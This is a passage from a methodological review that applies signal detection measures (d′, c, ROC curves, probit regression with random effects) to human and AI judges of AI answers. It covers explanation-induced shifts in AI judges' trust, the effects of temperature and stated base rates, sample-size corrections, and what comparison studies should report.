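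Of the five warnings and instructions tested, the most effective was an instruction to be conservative about accepting answers. With it, judges rejected 25% more wrong answers than with explanations alone, and accepted 11% more correct answers than without explanations. Because these comparisons use different baselines, they don't show whether the instruction improved discrimination or only reversed part of the shift in trust. The effect also varied widely between judges, with Gemma 3-12B rejecting 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers and InternVL3.5-8B rejecting 1 point fewer.

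### Open and proprietary models

The average does not show the large difference between the eight open models, which anyone can download, and the six proprietary ones. These values come from each judge's published rates, averaged within each group.

| Judges | Format | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Answer only | 68% | 54% | 0.39 | −0.29 |
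| Open | Plain justification | 85% | 75% | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| Proprietary | Answer only | 89% | 63% | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| Proprietary | Plain justification | 90% | 64% | 0.95 | −0.87 |

The proprietary models caught more errors with explanations because they had better sensitivity, not because they were more skeptical of the explanations. They were already more trusting than the open models without explanations, and adding explanations brought the open models to roughly the same criterion.

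Two proprietary models were exceptions to the trust shift. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more skeptical by almost the same amount with plausible explanations and with filler, so the explanations' content seems not to have mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna's d′ rose by 0.50 with a plain justification, but also by 0.29 with filler, which contains nothing that could help. Each judge's d′ is calculated from 180 answers, so part of both gains may be due to chance.

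All the judges ran at the lowest available reasoning setting, so the results probably understate what the stronger ones can do. But when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a rating, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

### Explanations that make AI judges more skeptical

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues had the opposite result. Each extra level of detail about how a model had checked its recommendation raised the odds of a false rejection by about 44%. In the most susceptible judge, false rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open models, and two Claude models' judgments hardly changed.

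A difference between the tasks may explain this. Cai and colleagues' judges often couldn't work out the answer from the image, so the explanation was the most usable evidence they had. In the restaurant task, judges could always see a review that exposed the error, and they had instructions to verify claims before deciding. A longer explanation gave them more claims to verify. When the reviews didn't name their restaurant, judges said in about 60% of false rejections that they couldn't connect the evidence to the recommendation. Labeling the reviews removed this complaint and many, but not all, of the false rejections.

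*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) found something similar. When AI judges had to check longer stretches of work at once, their stated reasons for rejection shifted from specific mistakes toward evidence they couldn't verify. A judge's stated reason may not be the real cause, but the two studies' findings are consistent.

### The leaning toward acceptance

Researchers often report that AI judges lean toward accepting answers, and several recent papers give the rates at which judges accept incorrect answers and reject correct ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and over 75% of the invalid feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, gives rates for a language model judging maths solutions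 and for AceMath-7B-RM, a specialized scoring model.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code feedback: judge exactly at 96% and 75% | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Code feedback: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Code feedback: reject if 4 of 14 judges reject | 95.5% | 69.1% | 1.20 | −1.10 |
| Maths: language model | 83.8% | 33.6% | 1.41 | −0.28 |
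| Maths: AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 2.33 | +0.89 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge and accepted the least valid feedback. Its d′ is almost the same as for a judge at the limits in the first row, so it seems to have been stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. With about 7.5% of the feedback invalid, its pooled accuracy would be 82%, compared with 91% for that judge and 92.5% for one that accepted everything.

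Combining 14 judges hardly helped. If their mistakes were independent, 14 judges like the one in the first row would reject 48% of the invalid feedback and almost none of the valid feedback under the four-vote rule. The actual panel rejected 31% of the invalid feedback and 4.5% of the valid feedback, as one would expect if the models tend to miss the same errors.

An AI judge may be especially lenient toward answers like its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on problems from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or closely related models, but slightly fewer of those from other model families. A model that made a mistake may well miss it when judging. In the study by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers in the main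 set. When it judged the bare answers, it accepted 82% of the wrong ones, more than any other model.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a problem's difficulty mainly affects whether AI judges recognize correct answers, while the ability of the model that wrote the answer affects how easily they detect wrong ones. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's mistakes may therefore not apply to another's.

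Examples in the prompt can also bias a judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judging answers about videos was given sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, the model accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, 29.5 percentage points more than people did. An equal skew toward rejection had almost no effect.

Some AI judges reject too many correct answers. AceMath-7B-RM rejected nearly two in five correct solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs accepted only 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones, and every model's programs leaned toward rejection. Perhaps a program rejects any solution its author didn't anticipate, while a model reading an answer accepts it when its correctness is unclear.

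Some evidence that AI judges lean toward accepting answers is weaker than it looks. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports that roughly 60–65% of its three best judges' errors were false acceptances, and links this to a "default accept" bias. But a judge with no bias would produce the same figure if 60–65% of the answers were wrong.

### Sampling temperature as a supposed criterion

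Language models have a setting called *temperature*, which looks like a convenient way to move an AI judge's criterion. A model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most probable word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable words more often.

In a preregistered study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature works like a change in payoffs. If it did, changing the temperature would move c but leave the area under the ROC curve the same. Three small models each answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer as the evidence, and drew ROC curves by applying a series of fixed cutoffs, so the models never accepted or rejected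 anything themselves.

For the base version of Llama 3 on one set of questions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion c from −2.51 to −1.43 and increased the area under the ROC curve from 0.75 to 0.86. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%.

The analogy between temperature and payoffs fails because a person with new payoffs still judges the same items, while a model at a new temperature writes different answers. A high temperature probably adds many wrong answers made of improbable words, which are easy to tell from correct ones by their low probability. The larger area under the ROC curve therefore doesn't mean that the model knows more or judges better. The change in c is also hard to interpret, because answers with lower probabilities pass fewer of the fixed cutoffs.

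Raising a judge's temperature makes it noisier and lowers its sensitivity, even when the answers it judges stay the same. Suppose a judge gives a one-word verdict and accepts one answer with a probability of 90% and another with a probability of 10%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so the probabilities become 75% and 25%. They move toward each other, whereas a change in the criterion would move both in the same direction.

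Instructions worked no better in Cacioli's study. A prompt asking for caution barely changed the criterion c, slightly reduced sensitivity, and led two of the models to refuse 8–11% of the questions.

### Telling models the share

Telling judges what share of the items are signals comes closer to a pure test of bias, because the items stay the same. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models that 20% or 80% of the German texts they would see were AI-written, then asked whether a person or an AI had written them. The signal here is an AI-written text rather than a correct answer. The study compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with the versions their developers had trained further as assistants.

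Raising the stated share moved c toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, c couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same label. Across all 72, c shifted by an average of 1.19, while d′ changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. The stated share therefore mainly affected bias, but it also affected sensitivity, since the change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons, far more than chance would produce.

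The shifts were also the wrong size. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds would move by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds moved by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six assistants moved by 3.67 to 10.93 in response to the same sentence. Wording also mattered, since one assistant's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first.

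Swapping the order of the two possible answers in the question changed the criterion, c, by 0.78 on average. An AI judge's criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a comparison of formats has to keep the rest of the prompt identical.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Laubrock also compared people and models on the same material, which is rare. In a separate experiment, people distinguished AI-written chat messages from students' messages with an area under the curve of 0.82, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3. The six assistants had d′ values between −0.81 and 0.28. Four were clearly below zero, which means they tended to find the human messages more AI-like than the AI-written ones.

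Larger commercial models did better in a pilot, and the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 gave an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. But none of the four models in the pilot labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. A model can therefore match people's sensitivity and still have a criterion for answering "AI" so strict that its verdicts are of little use.

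Cai and colleagues have no such comparison, because the people in their study rated the questions and explanations but did not judge the candidate answers. The trust shift does resemble the one that Kim and colleagues found in people, which makes it more plausible that fluent support for an answer affects people and AI judges similarly. The resemblance provides little evidence about the size of the effect, which ranged from none to one standard deviation among the AI judges.

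People also use formats differently from AI judges. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, whereas an AI judge processes whatever text researchers put in its prompt. If sources improve an AI judge's d′, they contain usable information, but people may still ignore it. People might also benefit from sources that don't improve the AI judge's d′, because they may have knowledge the model lacks or notice details it doesn't detect.

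AI judges are most useful for choosing which formats to test in a human study and for catching flaws in the materials before paying participants. They also matter in their own right because developers use them to grade and train other models. A judge that more readily marks answers correct when they come with an explanation will overstate the performance of any model that explains its answers.

Before replacing people with an AI judge, researchers should have both judge the same answers in at least two formats and check whether c and d′ change in the same way. High agreement on individual verdicts in one format isn't enough, because an AI judge could agree with people about nearly every bare answer but accept more answers when explanations are added, while people accept fewer.

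## Estimating the measures from real judges, and when they mislead

Researchers have to estimate d′ and c from a limited number of verdicts before they can check whether both change in the same way for people and AI judges. Small numbers of answers, differences between judges and differences between questions can all distort the estimates. Even a very large study can mislead if the model of two equally wide normal curves doesn't fit the data.

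### Rates of 0 and 1

If a judge accepts all 20 correct answers in a test, H is 1. Because z(1) is infinite, d′ is infinite too. An F of 0 causes the same problem. But the judge is probably not perfect, and would eventually reject a correct answer if the test had more of them.

The usual remedy is the *log-linear correction*, which adds half a judgment to each of the four cells of the outcome table:

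H = (correct answers accepted + ½) / (correct answers + 1)

F = (wrong answers accepted + ½) / (wrong answers + 1)

If the same judge accepts 6 of 20 wrong answers, H becomes 20.5/21 and F becomes 6.5/21, which gives a d′ of 2.48. Another common rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, to 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) respectively, where N is the number of answers used to calculate the rate. It also gives a d′ of 2.48 here.

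The two rules don't always agree so well. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared them on simulated observers with known values of d′. The log-linear correction was usually more accurate and always slightly underestimated d′ on average, while the 1/(2N) rule could be too low or too high. Hautus notes that proponents of the log-linear correction recommend applying it to every observer's data, not just to the extreme cases.

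Neither rule works well for judges who accept nearly everything. One simulated observer had a true d′ of 1 and a false acceptance rate of 95%. The 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 with 50 items of each kind and 0.95 with 200 of each. Estimating d′ for very trusting judges, which are common among AI models, therefore takes many more answers than for neutral ones.

Dropping the judges with extreme rates biases the result, as does adjusting their numbers. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the average estimate for neutral observers with a true d′ of 2 and eight items of each kind. It is 2.04 if researchers replace a count of 0 with 0.5, 3.38 if they replace it with 0.0001, and 1.69 if they drop the extreme cases. With 64 items of each kind, all three methods give 2.04.

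The size of the bias depends on the number of answers, so the formats being compared should have equal numbers. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone was equally sensitive, but one group had 20 items of each kind and the other had 80. The group with fewer items had a significantly higher d′ in 8.8% of the experiments, instead of the 2.5% expected by chance. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) reports from further simulations that sample size and task difficulty can distort d′.

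Studies of AI answers often give each person far fewer than 20 answers of each kind. Participants in Palod and colleagues' exam-problem experiment saw four correct answers and four wrong ones. With the log-linear correction, someone who judged all eight correctly would have a d′ of only 2.56. Neutral judges with true d′ values of 1 and 2 would average about 0.91 and 1.66, so the correction would shrink the difference between them by a quarter. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw one correct and one wrong answer per format, so every individual rate was 0 or 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the log-linear correction for its tests of checking, but it also recommends estimating sensitivity across several tasks, because each task contains so few errors.

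### Pooling judges

Adding up the verdicts of all the judges before calculating d′ nearly always avoids extreme rates. But if the judges have different criteria, the pooled d′ is too low. Here are two judges who are equally sensitive, one trusting and one skeptical:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
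| Skeptical judge | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| Both pooled | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.28 | 0 |

The pooled figures describe a neutral judge of moderate ability, which neither person is. In the pooled data, whether an answer passes depends partly on who reads it, and the formula counts this as extra noise in the impressions.

Pooling distorts a comparison between formats less if judges differ by about the same amount in each format, but a new format can change how much they differ. For example, all judges might have a d′ of 2 and no bias on bare answers. Adding explanations might then make half of them as trusting as the first judge in the table and half as skeptical as the second. The pooled d′ would fall from 2 to 1.28, although no judge would have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

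The d′ values computed earlier for the human experiments mostly come from pooled rates, so they are probably a little too low. This matters less for comparisons between formats, unless judges disagreed more in some formats than in others.

### A regression that estimates both measures

Researchers can avoid both pooling and separate calculations for each judge by fitting a *probit regression*, which predicts the probability of acceptance on the z scale:

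z(probability of acceptance) = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × format + b₃ × correctness × format.

Correctness is coded +½ for a correct answer and −½ for a wrong one, and format is coded +½ for the new format and −½ for the old one. Within a format, d′ is the gap between correct and wrong answers on the z scale, which equals b₁ + b₃ × format. The midpoint between them is b₀ + b₂ × format, which equals −c. Going from the old format to the new one raises "format" by 1, so d′ changes by b₃ and c changes by −b₂.

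These are the coefficients for two comparisons between the invented formats:

| Coefficient | Meaning | From A to B | From A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | minus the average c | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| b₁ | average d′ | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| b₂ | minus the change in c | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| b₃ | change in d′ | 0 | 0.50 |

The interaction, b₃, tests whether the new format improved discrimination. The regression works on the z scale, so it avoids the problem with interactions measured in percentage points.

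The coding matters because many statistics programs code categories as 0 and 1 by default. If wrong answers and the old format are both coded 0, the format coefficient is the change for wrong answers only. It would be −0.50 for both comparisons in the table, which wrongly suggests that B and C make judges equally skeptical. The interaction is the same under either coding.

### Judges and questions as random effects

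The regression still pools everyone unless it allows for differences between judges. A *random effect* lets each judge differ from the average, and the model estimates how large these differences typically are. The model needs random effects for judges' criterion, sensitivity and reaction to the format. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) points out that people with no false alarms then don't need a separate correction, because the model estimates their d′ partly from everyone else's data.

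Questions need random effects too, because some correct answers look dubious to nearly everybody and some wrong ones look fine. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) gives an example using a synthetic copy of data from a lie detection study in which 106 people each judged 40 statements, half of them lies. Calculating d′ for each person and averaging the results gives 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.10. A probit regression with random effects for people and statements gives an average of 0.00, but its interval runs from −0.38 to 0.37, about four times as wide.

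The narrow interval answers the question of whether people like these can tell *these* 20 lies from *these* 20 truths. The wide one also covers other lies and truths of the same kind, which is usually what researchers want to know. In the tutorial's model, the statements differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.58 on the z scale. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the standard error of d′ can't fall below

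0.58 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.18.

The model's standard error is 0.19, so nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 40 statements, and recruiting another thousand people would hardly reduce it.

Ignoring differences between questions also lowers the estimated d′, as pooling judges does. If the questions' departures are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the pooled d′ is the true one divided by √(1 + τ²). When τ is 0.58, the pooled d′ is about 14% too low. Morey (2008) shows that with confidence ratings, averaging over people and items distorts the estimated width of the curves as well as d′, and that collecting more data does not remove the distortion.

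If judges see the same answers in both formats, most of the differences between questions cancel out when researchers compare the formats. But a format may help with some questions more than others, so the model should let the effect of format vary by question. If each question appears with both a correct and a wrong answer, the model should also let the effect of correctness vary by question.

### How many judgments a study needs

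For a single judge, Miller gives a standard approximation for the uncertainty in d′. In the notation used here it is

SE(d′)² = H(1 − H) / [n₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ × φ(z(F))²],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers and φ is the height of the normal curve. At format B's rates of 69% and 31%, with 20 answers of each kind, each of the two terms is 0.086. The standard error is √0.172, or 0.41. The 95% confidence interval for this judge's d′ of 0.99 therefore runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, which includes both a judge who is barely better than chance and one who is very good.

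The formula is reasonably accurate with at least 50 to 100 answers of each kind, but it understates the standard error for smaller tests. With 16 of each kind and a d′ of 1, it gives 0.46, while Miller's exact calculation gives 0.50.

The number of answers of the rarer kind limits precision. If the same judge sees 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, the formula gives a standard error of 0.69, although the total is still 40. This is a good reason to use a balanced test set even if few of the AI's answers will be wrong in practice.

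The standard error of c is half that of d′, because d′ is the difference between two z-scores and c is minus half their sum. A study therefore needs about four times as many judgments to detect a change in d′ as to detect an equally large change in c. Studies in this field commonly find that a format significantly changes c but not d′, but they may have been too small to detect a change in d′.

The next table shows roughly how many judgments a study needs for an 80% chance of finding a significant change from format B. These numbers apply only if all judgments are independent, so a real study will usually need more.

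| True change | Judgments of correct answers per format, with as many of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| c falls by 0.5 | 60 |
| d′ rises by 0.5 | 230 |
| d′ rises by 0.3 | 620 |
| d′ rises by 0.2 | 1,400 |

Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgments of each kind per format, and Kim and colleagues had 308. Both experiments could easily have missed an improvement of 0.2 or 0.3, which might still be useful.

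### When the curves have different widths

Even in a large, well-analyzed study, a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity if the curves for correct and wrong answers differ in width. For example, the curve for wrong answers to a set of exam problems might be wider because some are absurd and others are almost indistinguishable from a correct solution.

Suppose the wrong-answer curve is 1.25 times as wide as the correct-answer curve, and their centers are one standard deviation of the correct-answer curve apart. With the criterion at the center of the correct-answer curve, judges accept 50% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones, so d′ is 0.80. If they lower the criterion to the center of the wrong-answer curve, they accept 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and d′ rises to 1.00. The standard formula shows better discrimination, although the judges have only become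 more willing to accept answers. If the widths of the two curves were swapped, the same shift would lower d′ from 1.00 to 0.80.

The size of the false change depends on the ratio of the widths. If s is the standard deviation of the wrong-answer curve divided by that of the correct-answer curve, a pure change in bias changes d′ by

(s − 1) × change in z(F).

Here z(F) rises by 0.80, so d′ rises by 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

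Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008), in *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, simulated many experiments and found that d′, percent correct and two other measures often produced far too many false positives. The problem was smallest when the measure's assumptions matched the data. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, repeated this with 1,476 combinations of settings and 10,000 simulated experiments for each. The two conditions in every experiment differed only in bias.

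When the curves were equally wide, d′ wrongly showed a difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time, the expected rate for the significance test. When one curve was 25% wider than the other, the error rate grew with the size of the experiment. With 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, it was between 98% and 100%. Such an error would replicate almost every time, so a successful replication doesn't rule it out. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) likewise found that more trials don't reduce the bias that unequal widths cause.

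In memory research, the curve for previously seen items is typically about 25% wider than the curve for new ones. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for AI answers, and it may well depend on the task. The experiment by Cai and colleagues allows a rough check for AI judges. Their formats moved the average acceptance of wrong answers from 25.5%, with explanations of something else, to 71.4%, with the model's own reasoning. If those formats changed only bias, the acceptance rates imply an s of about 1.05, so the curves would be almost equally wide. The check isn't conclusive, because a real change in sensitivity could have hidden the effect of unequal widths, and because the rates are averages over 14 very different models.

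### Obvious and invisible errors

Much larger false changes can occur when errors are all-or-nothing. Suppose the judge always notices the mistake in half of the wrong answers, and the other half look exactly like correct answers. The judge rejects the first half and accepts the rest as often as it accepts correct answers, so F is always half of H.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
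|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 |
| 98% | 49% | 2.08 | −1.01 |

The judge notices the same errors in each row and only becomes more willing to accept everything else, yet d′ nearly triples. An explanation that only reassured people would therefore appear to make them much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

This could change the interpretation of the study by Irons and colleagues. People accepted 91% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones when they had the full article, compared with 98% and 60% when they had an explanation. Under the standard model, this difference is almost entirely a greater willingness to accept answers.

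But anyone who looks up an error such as placing a Scottish study in Canada will easily spot it, while people who can't look it up may have no way to notice it. In the all-or-nothing model, the share of errors that people notice is 1 − F/H. This is 71% with the full article, 77% with three passages and only 39% with an explanation. If this model is right, explanations made people much worse at spotting errors, and warning them to be more careful would not restore that ability. We can't tell from the acceptance rates alone which model is right. The truth is probably between the two, since people may skim an article or be unsure what it means.

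### ROC curves from confidence ratings

Researchers can test these assumptions by asking judges how confident they are. Four response options, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", are enough for a basic ROC curve. This table gives invented results for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| Rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 31 | 12 |
| Probably correct | 38 | 23 |
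| Probably incorrect | 24 | 31 |
| Definitely incorrect | 7 | 34 |

Each boundary between two ratings can serve as a criterion. A strict one counts only "definitely correct" as acceptance, a middle one also counts "probably correct", and a lenient one counts everything except "definitely incorrect". Adding up the rows from the top gives three points on the curve. (The last column contains d_a, an alternative to d′.)

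| Criterion | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 31% | 12% | −0.50 | −1.17 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Middle | 69% | 35% | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Lenient | 93% | 66% | 1.48 | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.85 |

If the curves were normal and equally wide, d′ would be the same in every row, but here it rises steadily as the criterion becomes more lenient. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line if the curves are normal, whatever their widths, and the slope of that line is the ratio of the widths, s. In this example z(H) rises by 1.97 while z(F) rises by 1.59, so the slope is 1.24, which means the wrong answers are about a quarter more varied than the correct ones.

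d_a corrects for this by measuring the distance between the centers in units of the two curves' average width (the root mean square of their standard deviations):

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

d_a equals d′ when s is 1. In the example, d_a is almost the same at every criterion, as a measure of sensitivity should be. In simulations by Levi and colleagues, the false positive rate with d_a stayed near 5% whether the normal curves had equal or unequal widths. Their method calculates the slope separately for each person and needs at least three usable points in each condition, so it suits studies in which each judge sees many answers. With fewer answers per judge, a regression for ratings can estimate the slope for all judges together.

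The area under the ROC curve, which matches accuracy in a forced choice, is another good summary. For normal curves it equals Φ(d_a/√2), or 73% in the example. Researchers can also join the points with straight lines and measure the area under them, which doesn't require normal curves. This gives a slightly lower figure, 71%, because the lines cut off the bulges of the curve. The loss depends on where the points lie. If a format makes judges use only the top two ratings, most of the curve has no points, and the measured area may fall even though sensitivity hasn't changed. Levi and colleagues note that even this area can depend on bias.

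The shape of the curve also helps identify all-or-nothing errors. If judges notice half of the errors with certainty, they will give those wrong answers the lowest rating, and the other wrong answers will get the same mix of ratings as the correct ones. The ROC curve then rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point where judges accept all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. A bowed curve would count against this explanation.

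Ratings can also help researchers avoid corrections for rates of 0 and 1, as Hautus suggests. Even if one boundary gives an extreme rate, others usually don't, and researchers can merge neighboring ratings that hardly anyone used. Some experiments, including those by Cai and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, already collect ratings but reduce them to acceptance and rejection to calculate error rates.

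### A′ and hidden assumptions

Researchers who distrust normal curves sometimes use A′ ("A prime"), which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

It is 0.5 for a judge who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. Many papers describe it as nonparametric, meaning it assumes no particular shape for the curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) describes it this way and uses it to score how accurate and relevant a recommender system's explanations are.

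But infinitely many ROC curves pass through any one pair of rates, so a formula that computes one area from that pair has to favor some curves over others. Levi and colleagues report that A′ implicitly assumes either rectangular or logistic curves, depending on how sensitive the judge is. This assumption is at least as strong as the one behind d′, though it is harder to notice.

If the normal model is correct, a pure shift toward trust would look like a considerable loss of sensitivity when measured by A′. A neutral judge with a d′ of 2 has an A′ of 0.91. If the judge's c moves to −1 and d′ stays the same, A′ falls to 0.86, the value for a neutral judge with a d′ of only 1.56. In simulations by Levi and colleagues, A′ had high rates of false positives under equal-width normal curves, while d′ worked well. Instead of A′, Verde and colleagues prefer an area calculated from a fitted normal ROC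 curve.

Balanced accuracy and Youden's J also implicitly assume that the ROC curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. If judges gave no ratings, it is probably best to report d′ and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible assumptions, such as s = 0.8, s = 1.25, and the all-or-nothing model.

### Different wrong answers in each format

Each of these measures depends on the judge, the format and the set of answers. If the answers differ between formats, a difference in d′ may come from the answers rather than the formats.

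Suppose a judge accepts 84% of correct answers in both an old and a new format. In both formats, the judge also accepts 16% of wrong answers with blatant mistakes and 69% of those with subtle mistakes. If 80% of the wrong answers in the old format are subtle, the judge accepts 58% of them overall and has a d′ of 0.79. If only 20% are subtle in the new format, the judge accepts 27% and has a d′ of 1.63. The d′ is higher because more of the mistakes are easy to find, not because the new format helps the judge.

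The opposite problem is at least as likely when researchers ask a model to write new answers for each format. Reasoning before answering may help the model avoid its most obvious mistakes, so the wrong answers that remain will be harder to detect. d′ could then fall even if the reasoning helps judges assess any given answer. Balancing the number of correct and wrong answers doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't control how obvious the mistakes are.

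Choosing the answers for each format at random removes systematic differences but leaves a lot of noise. With 20 correct and 20 wrong answers per format, and questions as varied as the statements in the lie detection example, the change in d′ has a standard error of at least 0.26, however many judges take part. Using the same answers in every format removes most of this noise. One group of judges can see an answer in the old format and another group can see it in the new one, so no judge has to see it twice.

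Researchers studying how training changes a model's answers can't keep those answers fixed. Wen and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing false acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Researchers could also show a separate group of judges only the final answers from each version of the model. If d′ differs between these bare answers, the difference in d′ between the full outputs probably has causes other than presentation. Without such checks, the experiment measures how well people judge each model's output as a whole, which is useful but provides little evidence about the effect of presentation.

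### What a study should report

A study that compares formats should report:

- how many correct and wrong answers judges accepted and rejected in each format, ideally with every verdict labeled by judge and question
- the share of wrong answers in the test and in any practice items, and what judges knew about it
- where the answers came from, and whether all formats used the same ones
- which kind of answer is the signal, what a negative c means, and how "unsure" responses counted
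- d′, c and their changes between formats, with confidence intervals that allow for differences between judges and between questions
- any correction for rates of 0 or 1, and any judges left out
- the ROC curve, its slope and the area under it, if judges gave confidence ratings
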